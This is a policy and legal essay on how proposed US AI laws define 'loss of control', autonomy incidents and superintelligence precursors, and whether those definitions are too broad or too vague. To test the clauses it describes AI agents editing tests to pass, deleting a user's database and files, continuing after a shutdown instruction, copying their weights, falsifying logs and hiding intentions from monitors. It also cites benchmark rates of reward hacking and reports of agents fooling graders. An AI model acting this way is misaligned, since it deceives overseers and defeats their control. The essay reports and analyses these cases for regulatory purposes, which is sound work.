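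The Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is harder to score. It sets a harm threshold for unintended conduct, so its drafters evidently thought an ordinary malfunction should count only if it does great harm. But the loss-of-control item has no such threshold, and a lawyer can describe much unintended conduct as the pursuit of an unintended goal. The edited tests therefore count as a loss of control, even though they did almost no damage.

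The clause might or might not cover the deletion of the database. The agent was trying to clear space, as its operator wanted, and only its method was wrong. The bill's example about disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context" would probably settle the question if the database had belonged to a hospital or a power company, but it doesn't settle it for an ordinary business.

An "arguable" in the table is a sign of vagueness, and the FRONTIER Act's undefined loss-of-control item would produce little else.

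### What a hit costs

Under S. 2938, the $300 refund leads to no report and no fine, and affects only the Department of Energy's estimates. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the bill is still "a de facto regulatory scheme" because developers must hand over information or face penalties. The blog expects it to grow into active regulation.

The bill's supporters expect much the same and welcome it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence a threat to everyone, supports the bill as a foundation for permanent federal oversight. It also praises the bill for targeting the failures most likely to cause a civilisational catastrophe. By that standard, the definition should not cover a support bot's refund. The wording of S. 2938 is therefore too broad even for the purpose its supporters describe,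 but the immediate effect is to make the department's figures less reliable.

Meeting the Kill Switch Act's definition has more serious consequences, because the company would have to report the edited tests and could face an emergency order. A complete shutdown over a few edited tests would be hard to defend in court as proportionate, but the company would have to comply while it challenged the order. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this prospect worries businesses that depend on these models. It says shutdown orders would follow "catastrophic incidents", but the Act's definition doesn't require a catastrophe.

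Supporters of the Kill Switch Act could reply that the bill is partly meant to deal with malfunctions. One backer quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu lists malfunctions, alongside serious harm and loss of control, among the reasons companies should have to be able to switch their systems off. Malfunctions are a good reason to require companies to keep a working shutdown capability, but a much weaker reason to make them report every malfunction separately, so the objection succeeds against the reporting duty. Congress could narrow "covered incident" without weakening the shutdown requirement, because that requirement applies before anything has gone wrong.

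### A million runs a day

How much this matters depends on how often agents misbehave. The best recent numbers come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that passes a task's checks without properly doing the task. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one did this. It files the results under "Loss of control", a label that several bills also use.

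The table applies some of these rates to a company whose customers start a million agent runs a day, which is a round number for the arithmetic, not an estimate. The last column shows the results if agents cheat a thousand times less often in real use than in the tests.

| Model | Cheating rate in tests | Cheating runs per day | At a thousandth of the test rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 | 8 |
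| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41,000 | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 | 80 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509,000 | 509 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 | 628 |

Suppose each of these runs were a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act and each report took one hour to write. At the test rates, the developer of the best model would need 1,000 people working eight-hour days to write the reports, and the developer of the worst would need 78,500. At a thousandth of those rates, the number of people needed would range from one to about 79. Even at the lowest of these rates, a single company would send the Secretary 2,920 reports a year about edited tests and similar shortcuts. The Secretary would set the reporting duty by rule and might let companies report many incidents together, but the bill doesn't mention combined reports.

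In practice a company would report fewer incidents, because the 15 days start only when it becomes aware of one. Since a model's output often doesn't disclose cheating, a company mostly learns of it by looking. The companies that look hardest would therefore have the most to report, which gives companies an incentive to look less.

Frequent small incidents cause a different problem for S. 2938. Suppose the Department of Energy ran each model a thousand times and checked whether any run produced an adverse incident. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would have a 99.97% chance of cheating at least once (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰), and a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs would be practically certain to. The test would almost always give both models the same result, although one cheats nearly 80 times as often. The department could avoid this by publishing a rate per run for each kind of incident, but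 the bill requires only data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents".

### Why test rates are not deployment rates

The figures for a million runs are not forecasts. A test can measure cheating only if it contains some way to cheat, and plenty of ordinary work offers none. Gray Swan's average also weights the 25 scenarios equally, while customers use agents for varying mixtures of jobs. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Faisal gives the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, as 1.2% to 7.8%, or 12,000 to 78,000 runs with cheating in a million.

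Small changes in an agent's environment have large effects on how often it cheats. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman made a test environment harder to exploit and cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. A business with well-protected systems might therefore see far less cheating than the tests suggest. But models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a business that gives its agents difficult work might see more.

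The measured rate of cheating also depends on the instructions models receive and on how cheating is counted. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity problems and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts, or about 15% of all attempts. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. When Kouremetis added strict warnings against cheating, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

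The legal and test definitions also differ. According to Faisal's summary, Gray Swan counts cases where an agent crosses a boundary it should have respected, such as deleting the build file. It is arguable whether such a deletion is an incident under the Kill Switch Act.

Evidence from real use is much thinner. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, including 622 about destructive actions and 217 about reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and a language model sorted them into categories. The collection doesn't count runs that went well, so it can't show how often agents fail in these ways.

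The reports do give some idea of severity. About 79% describe negligible harm or a loss the user could recover from, and 3.4% describe something irreversible or critical. People probably post about dramatic failures more readily than dull ones, so the true share of trivial incidents may well be higher. A clause without a harm requirement would cover many trivial incidents along with the 121 severe ones.

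### Whether trivial cheating is worth reporting

If a law's purpose is early warning, it has some reason to cover the edited tests. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the claim that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents sometimes reason explicitly about how to fool their graders, and sometimes cheat after being told not to.

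But a regulator would learn most of this from the rate and how it changes. If a new model cheats five times as often as the last one, officials should hear about it. A quarterly count for each model, broken down by type of cheating and amount of harm, would tell them more than 8,000 separate accounts of edited tests and take less work. A drafter could add this count to the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers already send the state under SB 53. Developers could then file individual reports only for incidents that somebody needs to investigate.

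### Phishing under SB 1047

In August 2024 a coalition of business groups urged California's legislators to reject SB 1047. In their letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, they complained that the bill defined "critical harms" so broadly that the term covered "automated phishing campaigns" as well as weapons of mass destruction. Phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or money, usually by email, is a common crime, so the bill would have been badly over-inclusive if it had treated an ordinary phishing campaign as a critical harm.

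The August 2024 definition covered phishing as a type of conduct. A model that ran a phishing fraud with limited human oversight would be doing something that, for a person, is a crime requiring intent, and the victims would lose property. But the definition also required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If each victim lost $2,000, the campaign would need 250,000 victims to reach that amount. Fraud on that scale is unusual, and a law about catastrophic harm has good reason to cover it.

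The letter makes a better point about the bill's consequences. SB 1047 would have banned releasing unreasonably risky models, so a developer would have had to consider fraud before any took place. A model that writes persuasive emails could in principle contribute to a very large fraud. In discussing chemical and biological weapons, the coalition asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't rule out what third parties might do with it. The same question arises for phishing. But this is an objection to the duty of care, and removing phishing from the definition would not answer it.

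SB 53, which California's legislators passed later, still covers phishing. Its autonomy clause expressly includes "theft by false pretense", which describes many phishing scams, but it raises the financial threshold to over $1 billion and requires the harm to arise from a single incident. The phishing example therefore fails as an objection to the scope of SB 1047's definition and is even weaker against SB 53's.

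The letter also objected that the bill was both too broad and too narrow because it identified dangerous models by their computing power and cost. That criticism is sounder, but it concerns which models the bill covered, not autonomy.

### The ban on "precursors"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, covers systems based on their capabilities rather than their past behavior. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal department had set safety rules. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

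The bill's most disputed part is a further ban on systems that might lead to superintelligence. Del Schlangen objected to it in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026. The bill names six "precursor" traits, which it treats as possible steps towards superintelligence, and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

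A clause like this produces the same result in all six cases. If the model behind the overnight agent can deceive people, the ban applies to it, even though the agent spent the night doing exactly what it was told. We therefore have to test the clause on a list of models instead of a list of events. As evidence that current models would fail, Schlangen cites the sponsors' own press release, in which they said that today's systems can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

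Current models may even come close to meeting the bill's main definition of superintelligence, which, according to the sponsors' summary, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

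S. 2938 defines superintelligence more narrowly. A system must be able to work autonomously for long periods, match people across most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. In the summary of S. 5493, human-level performance alone is enough.

The sponsors can reply that the bill is meant to cover current models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control", and Casar has said that existing models are already too powerful to control properly. If that is the purpose, covering those models doesn't make the bill over-inclusive. Schlangen disagrees with the purpose itself, so narrowing the definition would not resolve the dispute.

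This reply doesn't fit some of the sponsors' other statements. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The pause on advanced development is also supposed to end once the new department has its rules. But if every leading model already has a banned trait, ending the pause would not make any of them legal. According to the summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might get a model approved after training it not to hack. Removing the capacity to deceive from a system that writes fluent prose seems much harder.

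Some people who share the sponsors' worries think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". By November Casar himself was calling for a "skinny bill" limited to AI that builds better AI, though he hadn't given up the broader one.

The objection is strongest when it concerns who could be punished. If the law's purpose is to stop a few laboratories from building uncontrollable machines, there is little reason to prosecute their customers. On Schlangen's account, however, the ban covers anyone who possesses a system with a listed trait, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A hospital that runs a downloaded copy of a capable model to sort its appointment letters possesses such a system, because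 the model can write a convincing lie, and its managers could hardly claim not to know this.

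## Testing whether a clause is too vague to obey

The hospital would complain that the law covers too much. A company might instead complain that it cannot tell whether a law covers it, and in the United States that complaint can defeat the law in court. The Constitution's guarantees of due process bar the government from punishing anyone under a law too vague to follow, and lawyers call such a law "void for vagueness". But courts tolerate a good deal of imprecision before they strike down a law, so a clause can be badly drafted without being unconstitutional.

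One way to test a clause is to write out every fact of a borderline case and ask several lawyers separately whether the clause covers it, yes or no. If they disagree despite having all the facts, the wording is at fault. Whether the clause is also unconstitutional depends on a line of Supreme Court cases, most of them about protesters, loiterers and shopkeepers.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

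*Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) concerned a demonstration outside an Illinois high school and an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. The Court explained that vague laws punish people without fair warning and leave police, judges and juries to decide case by case what the law is. But it upheld the ordinance, remarking that nobody can expect mathematical certainty from language. Although "disturbs" is imprecise, the ordinance applied only next to a school in session, so people could tell what sort of noise would break it.

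In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague a California law that made it a crime for someone loitering on the streets to refuse the police "credible and reliable" identification. The statute did not define what met that standard, so each officer decided on the spot who had complied. Edward Lawson, who liked to walk at night, had been stopped under the law about 15 times in two years. The Court considered the lack of enforcement standards a more serious defect than the lack of notice.

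The same is probably true of AI clauses. A company with a legal department can tolerate some doubt about what "loss of control" means. It is much worse off if an official can pick any of last month's malfunctions and decide that it counted as a loss of control. Breadth alone doesn't create this problem. Speed limits leave the police plenty of choice about whom to stop, but courts don't call them vague, because everyone knows what the limit is.

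### Why companies get less protection

Defenders of AI reporting laws will find *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the most useful of these cases. An Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs, and a shop that sold pipes sued before anyone had enforced the ordinance against it. The Court upheld the ordinance and explained that the strictness of the test varies:

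- Economic rules get more leeway, because businesses can read the law in advance and often ask officials what it means.
- Civil penalties get more leeway than criminal ones, because a wrong guess costs less.
- Scienter, a requirement that the person acted with a stated mental state such as knowledge, makes a law easier to defend, since someone who acted knowingly has less reason to claim surprise.
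- Laws that threaten free speech or another constitutional right get the least leeway.

A company that challenges a whole statute before anyone enforces it has a harder task than one fighting a particular fine. A company whose own conduct plainly falls within a law also cannot normally win by pointing to someone else's borderline case. For example, if a developer's model copied out its own weights and falsified the activity log, the developer would not succeed by arguing that the AI Kill Switch Act is unclear about an agent that edits tests.

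Calling a law civil doesn't settle how strict the vagueness test is. The ordinance in *Flipside* carried fines of up to $500, yet the Court said its stigmatising effect might call for a fairly strict test. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court applied the strictest version to a deportation, which is formally a civil matter, because the person stood to lose so much. A company facing a penalty of $20 million a day would cite both cases, although a financial penalty differs from deportation, which can take away a person's home.

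### Grading the risk of an imagined case

*Dimaya* followed *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which concerned a federal law that gave longer sentences to people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause defined a violent felony to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to picture the ordinary case of the crime, rather than consider what the defendant had done, and then decide whether its risk was serious enough. The Court held the clause void because judges had no reliable way to identify the ordinary case or to decide how much risk was enough. In *Dimaya*, the Court struck down a similar clause in immigration law.

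These rulings don't endanger every law that mentions risk. In *Johnson* the Court accepted that a jury can usually apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. SB 53 mostly requires this kind of judgment, about whether a particular developer's model created a foreseeable and material risk of a listed harm. That forecast may be difficult, but it concerns a real system with test results and logs. The autonomy clause requires a court to suppose that a human had done what the model did, which is odd, but the court would still be judging real conduct.

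### "Overbroad" in court and in a letter

Lobbyists often call bills overbroad in their letters, but the constitutional doctrine of overbreadth is part of free-speech law. It lets someone challenge a law that would punish a substantial amount of other people's protected speech, even if the challenger's own speech could lawfully be punished. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court said it had not recognised the doctrine outside that setting. A complaint that an incident definition covers too many software faults is therefore a policy objection, which legislators may accept or reject.

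In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2839, California's law on deceptive election deepfakes, on free-speech grounds in *Kohls v. Bonta*. A developer might likewise argue that a duty to publish a safety plan compels it to speak, but that argument would not challenge the definition of "evading" control.

xAI made a true vagueness claim at the end of 2025, when it sued over AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. The dispute is about how much a developer must reveal about its datasets, so even a final ruling would tell drafters little about conduct clauses.

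European Union law has a comparable principle, legal certainty. The Court of Justice requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their obligations, and is stricter when a rule can cost them money. But it expects businesses to take legal advice, and it accepts that judges may clarify a general term gradually. A developer could not easily use the principle against the EU's description of loss of control, because that description is in a voluntary code. A fine would have to be based on the AI Act itself, whose duty to assess "systemic risk" is even more general.

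### What the critics attack

In March 2024, CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, joined the California Chamber of Commerce and six other groups in a letter opposing SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm invested in nearly 100 AI companies, sent its own letter that August. New York's RAISE Act drew similar opposition in 2025. The R Street Institute (2025), a think tank, wrote to legislators with several trade and policy groups, and the AI Alliance (2025) wrote on behalf of open-source developers. Reason Foundation's commentary *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticised the powers the Act gave to officials.

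| Critic | Wording or duty attacked | Autonomy or evasion clause? | Kind of complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | "Unsafe" behaviour | Yes | Vagueness |
| CCIA | "Covered model"; coming close to a "hazardous capability"; who "operates" a computing cluster | No | Vagueness |
| CCIA | Certifying that a model is safe before training it | No | Impossibility |
| Andreessen Horowitz | "Artificial intelligence"; "reasonable assurance" | No | Vagueness |
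| AI Alliance | Standards for the safety protocol; foreseeable downstream uses | No | Vagueness |
| R Street Institute | Liability for misuse by third parties | No | Breadth and impossibility |
| Reason Foundation | "Unreasonable risk" | No | Official discretion |

Only the complaint about "unsafe" concerns an autonomy clause, the early SB 1047 item on a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". CCIA and its allies pointed out that the bill never defined "unsafe", so developers would have to guess whether to report.

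The criticism that "unsafe" was vague was right about the drafting. If several lawyers read the full log of an agent that deleted 200 of its user's holiday photographs overnight, some will call the agent unsafe and others merely careless. But the constitutional argument was weak, because "unsafe" is an everyday word and the duty was to file a report. The legislature dropped the word anyway, leaving a new harm condition to narrow the clause.

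The same letter has better examples of vagueness. SB 1047 would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform like one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, judged on commonly used benchmarks. A company could know everything about its model and still not know which benchmarks counted. The bill would also have regulated anyone who "operates" a computing cluster, which might mean the owner of the machines, the owner of the software running them, or the customer renting them, though a one-sentence definition would fix that.

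Andreessen Horowitz warned that vague laws may be constitutionally invalid, particularly when they carry criminal penalties. It complained that the definition of "artificial intelligence" used undefined words such as "outputs", "influence" and "environments". Almost any statute would fail if it had to define words like these. The term "reasonable assurance" was more open to this criticism, because the bill specified only that it meant less than certainty.

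The firm cited three vagueness cases, none of them about an AI statute or an ordinary business regulation. *FCC v. Fox* (2012), on television indecency, and *Butcher v. Knudsen* (2022), on the registration of political committees, both involved free speech. *United States v. Davis* (2019) struck down a clause that added years to prison sentences. *Fox* helps critics by showing that even a civil regulator must give fair notice, but it doesn't show that a reporting duty must meet the standard for a broadcasting ban or a prison term.

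SB 1047 did contain one criminal element at the time. Developers had to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and Andreessen Horowitz feared that an officer could be prosecuted for leaving out some remote disaster. But its letter also acknowledged that perjury in California requires wilfulness and knowledge of the facts. An officer whose honest estimate turned out to be wrong would have had a good defence. Legislators removed the perjury provision later that month.

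The firm's practical prediction is more convincing. The firm expected lawyers to advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited research on financial disclosures in which, past a certain point, analysts made worse decisions as companies disclosed more. The same could happen to incident reports, even under a clause that any court would uphold, if companies unsure what counts report everything.

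The two RAISE letters are less about vagueness than their tone suggests. The R Street Institute and its co-signers objected to an "exceptionally broad" liability standard and to making developers foresee other people's misuse, but they never called the bill vague. The AI Alliance complained of "vague standards", but it meant the written safety protocol, which had no benchmark for a satisfactory procedure. It also called foreseeability an "untested" concept. Courts have used foreseeability in negligence cases for well over a century, but they have little experience applying it to someone who publishes a model for anyone to modify.

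Reason Foundation came closest to the problem in *Kolender*. The commentary objected to the original RAISE Act's deployment ban, since dropped, because the Act gave no metrics or probability thresholds for an "unreasonable risk" and so left the attorney general to decide what was unreasonable. It also quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, an AI company that has supported regulation, who found some key definitions "overly broad/unclear". (The commentary puts the harm threshold at 100 million people seriously hurt. The figure in the Act was 100.)

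The comparison with *Kolender* is limited because a police officer who disliked Lawson's identification could arrest him on the spot, whereas New York's attorney general would have had to sue and persuade a judge.

### The replies

Encode, an advocacy group that supported RAISE, replied that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date and that industry would oppose them too. It argued that the Act used common legal standards such as "unreasonable risk", which courts already apply in many fields. This is a good answer for that phrase, because judges have decided what counts as an unreasonable risk for cars, drugs and staircases, and a developer's lawyer can read those decisions.

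The answer doesn't work for "loss of control" or "evading the control of". No established body of law defines when software has evaded someone's control, so a defender of those phrases must rely on their ordinary meaning and on the rest of the clause. Adding technical detail also wouldn't make these definitions go out of date much sooner. A drafter can specify that control is lost when a system keeps running for more than a stated time after a valid stop instruction, and that definition will make as much sense in 2036 as it does now.

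In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, a commentary on the Institute for Law & AI's website, Salib (2025) replied to the legal writer Kevin Frazier, who had criticised "appropriate", "unreasonable" and "safety protocol" in RAISE as vague. Salib didn't deny that the words were imprecise, but argued that the criticism would apply to any law, since all laws have some vague terms, and that general standards suit a field where nobody yet knows the best precautions. He also pointed out that SB 1047's sponsors had amended unclear wording when critics complained. For example, they clarified when a model had meaningfully caused a disaster by excluding cases in which it had only supplied information available elsewhere.

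That amendment wasn't about autonomy, but it shows that a specific complaint can lead to a specific fix. The history of the word "unsafe" shows the same for an autonomy clause. Salib is also right that a bill with some loose words may be better than no bill. That is a reason to vote for it, but it doesn't help a lawyer who has to advise a client whether an incident is reportable.

### When nobody can measure the thing

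Uncertainty can remain even when the words are clear. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) assessed OpenAI's proposed framework for federal law and found that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control. OpenAI proposed that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop them later with the companies it would evaluate. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also noted that the framework's rules on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability rely on the term "severe risk", which the framework does not define.

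How much this matters depends on the duty. If engineers can't agree on how to predict a bridge collapse, owners can still obey a rule to report one, but not a rule to measure the risk and keep it below an official limit. Similarly, a duty to report a loss of control after it happens requires a good description of the event but no evaluation method. Khan's criticism applies fully to a duty to test a new model for loss of control before release, because that duty does require a method.

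SB 53 partly avoids this difficulty because a large developer writes the plan it has to follow. The developer chooses its own assessment method, so it can hardly claim not to understand it. However, one company's assessment may not be comparable with another's.

Khan also cites cybersecurity as a warning. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Leaving a definition to an agency is reasonable if the duty takes effect only once the term is defined. The FRONTIER Act is worse in this respect, because it leaves "loss of control" undefined and doesn't assign anyone to define it.

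### A report, a shutdown and a prison term

The same doubtful phrase can pass the constitutional test for vagueness in a reporting rule but fail it in a criminal one, so a drafter should apply the test as strictly as the clause's actual penalty requires.

SB 53's duty to report a loss of control would very probably survive a vagueness challenge. It is an economic rule for companies with lawyers, the penalty is a civil fine of up to $1 million, and the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The law doesn't define "loss of control", but the duty applies only if someone has died or been injured, so a court would never have to consider the phrase on its own.

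The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so a court might have to. In the earlier example, an agent deletes another thousand old files after an engineer tells it to shut down. Lawyers given the full log would disagree about whether that was a loss of control. A court would probably refuse to strike down the whole provision, because a model that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running has escaped control under any reading. But a developer fined $1 million a day over the thousand files would have a decent chance of overturning the fine.

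The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, has heavier consequences and uses some more unusual terms. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes a system concealing an "intention" from a monitoring mechanism. Engineers can record what a model did and what it wrote about its reasons, but they disagree about whether either reveals an intention. "Another high-stakes context" is also undefined, but it follows "critical infrastructure", so a judge has something to compare it with.

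A company that misinterprets these words could face a large penalty. If an official decided 100 days after a report was due that the event had been a covered incident, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, at $2 million a day. The company would get notice and a hearing before any penalty. Its good faith and degree of blame would affect the amount, but under the U.S. House of Representatives bill they would not excuse the violation.

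Fair notice is a much weaker objection to the $20 million daily penalty for breaching the emergency-order provisions, because by then the company has an order addressed to it and knows what it has to do. The problem is the official's discretion to issue the order. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in their Lawfare article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger an AI shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

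H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who decides. The Secretary of Homeland Security does, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill also lists the main measures, from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system, although the list is not exhaustive. It is much less clear about when those measures may be used. The Secretary needs only to find that a covered incident has occurred, however trivial. If most large developers have such an incident every week, this requirement does little to restrain the Secretary, who can choose which of them to act against.

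A court would probably still uphold the power. Each order must be proportionate and reported to Congress by the Secretary, and the company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it within 60 days. Lawson had no comparable safeguards when police stopped him on the street. Judges would be more likely to cancel a disproportionate order, or to read "loss of control" narrowly, than to strike down the section. Congress could remove much of the doubt by letting companies ask in advance whether a type of event counts, and by fining them for a missed report only after the Secretary has answered.

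The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would face the strictest test, because it could send people to prison for up to 20 years. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The banned systems would include any that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Such a system is harder to recognise than a nuclear weapon, and prosecutors could never show a jury a completed example of either outcome.

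The ban on precursors is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists six. If the six are only examples, a jury might have to decide whether an unlisted trait, such as a longer memory, could lead to a kind of system that nobody has built. This resembles the clause in *Johnson*, because the jury would have to imagine a chain of events with no guidance on how likely it must be. A court would probably strike down such general wording in a law that carries a prison sentence.

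If the list is complete, the question is harder to decide. One listed trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's role in the research. Reason accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling is "greatly", but considers "automate" clear enough to cover today's models. That word may be less clear than Reason suggests, because the clause doesn't specify how much of the research process must be automated. It could mean anything from a short script that starts training runs overnight to a system that runs a laboratory without staff.

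Criminal liability requires at least recklessness, which helps the bill somewhat against a vagueness challenge. A reckless person knows of a risk and takes it anyway, so an employee with no idea what the model could do would have a defence. But the requirement does little to protect an engineer who knows exactly what the model can do and cannot tell whether that counts as automating research. The sponsors' press release says that current models already qualify, which might make it harder for that engineer to claim surprise, but it cannot substitute for a definition in the bill.

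A court that wanted to save the ban could strike "could lead to" and keep the listed traits, or read "automate" to mean full automation. Judges sometimes narrow vague statutes to save them, as the Supreme Court did in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) when it limited a fraud law to bribes and kickbacks. If the sponsors want to ban systems well short of full automation, they would do better to have the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence publish a list of banned systems by name, and to prosecute only people who build or keep a system after it is listed.

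## Narrowing by intent

A recklessness requirement, like the one in the proposed superintelligence ban, protects people who did not realise what they were risking. Drafters who want to narrow a clause often turn to intent for the same reason, but the word covers three quite different devices:

- The developer's state of mind. The clause applies only if the company acted knowingly or recklessly.
- The human-crime comparison. The clause applies only if the model's conduct would have been a crime had a person done it, as in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.
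- The model's own aims. The clause applies if the model pursues a goal that nobody gave it, or deceives someone, as in the AI Kill Switch Act.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks whether the person's or the model's mental state should count when a person leaves a controversial decision to an AI system. Adding only the word "intentionally" to a clause doesn't settle this.

### What the developer knew

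The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, ranks states of mind. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) explains that, under the code, a person acts purposely if causing the result is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that the result is practically certain. Recklessness ranks below these, followed by negligence, which means missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

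New York has tried two versions of this device. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in their safety documents. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), drops "knowingly" but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. SB 53 has the same exemption, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the changes that narrowed the bill. An honest but careless company would escape liability under the 2025 wording, because the state had to prove knowledge, but probably not under the current wording, because a careless statement is seldom reasonable.

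The evidence needed to apply an intent requirement is in the company's own emails, test results and alerts. Even with all of it, a company's knowledge can be hard to establish, since an engineer may see a warning long before the lawyer who files reports hears about it.

Narrowing by intent suits a rule about statements, because the developer makes the statements, but it works badly in the definition of an incident. If a bill counted a loss of control only when the developer had known that its model was likely to escape, it would exclude every surprise, and surprises are the incidents that most need reporting under an early-warning law. It would still include trivial malfunctions that everybody expected.

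A knowledge requirement also gives a company a reason not to look for problems. Courts can partly address this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. Ashton mentions that American courts have applied it in environmental cases to company officers who had insulated themselves by delegating to subordinates. But a prosecutor has to show that the avoidance was deliberate, and a company that merely bought a cheap monitoring tool can deny that. Amended RAISE handles this better by starting the reporting deadline once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

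The developer's state of mind fits better in the rules on penalties. An early version of SB 1047, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), treated a developer as compliant if it had wrongly but in good faith ruled out dangerous capabilities in its model, reported the error within 30 days of finishing training, and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. A developer that had relied on an unreasonable determination got no protection. A drafter could likewise require companies to report every covered incident but fine only those that knowingly or recklessly failed to do so.

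*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) offers a theory for grading fault in this way. It traces intention through the people at each layer of an AI system and grades each party by what it knew or should have known. Under this theory, training one model with signals from another lengthens the chain but doesn't break it, much as adults can be held responsible for harm done by a child or a domesticated animal. Similarly, California's AB 316 stops a defendant in a lawsuit from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025). Both help decide who should pay for harm, but neither helps a developer decide whether an event was a loss of control.

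### If a person had done it

SB 53's autonomy clause covers unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This excludes lawful work, such as the overnight agent's. The comparison with a human also lets the clause apply even though a model can't currently commit a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the traditional reasons that it can't, namely that AI agents lack legal personhood, intent, capacity and knowledge, and concludes that a crime directed by an AI agent can leave nobody clearly responsible. Ashton adds that the owner may also escape liability, because nobody can be an accessory unless there is a crime.

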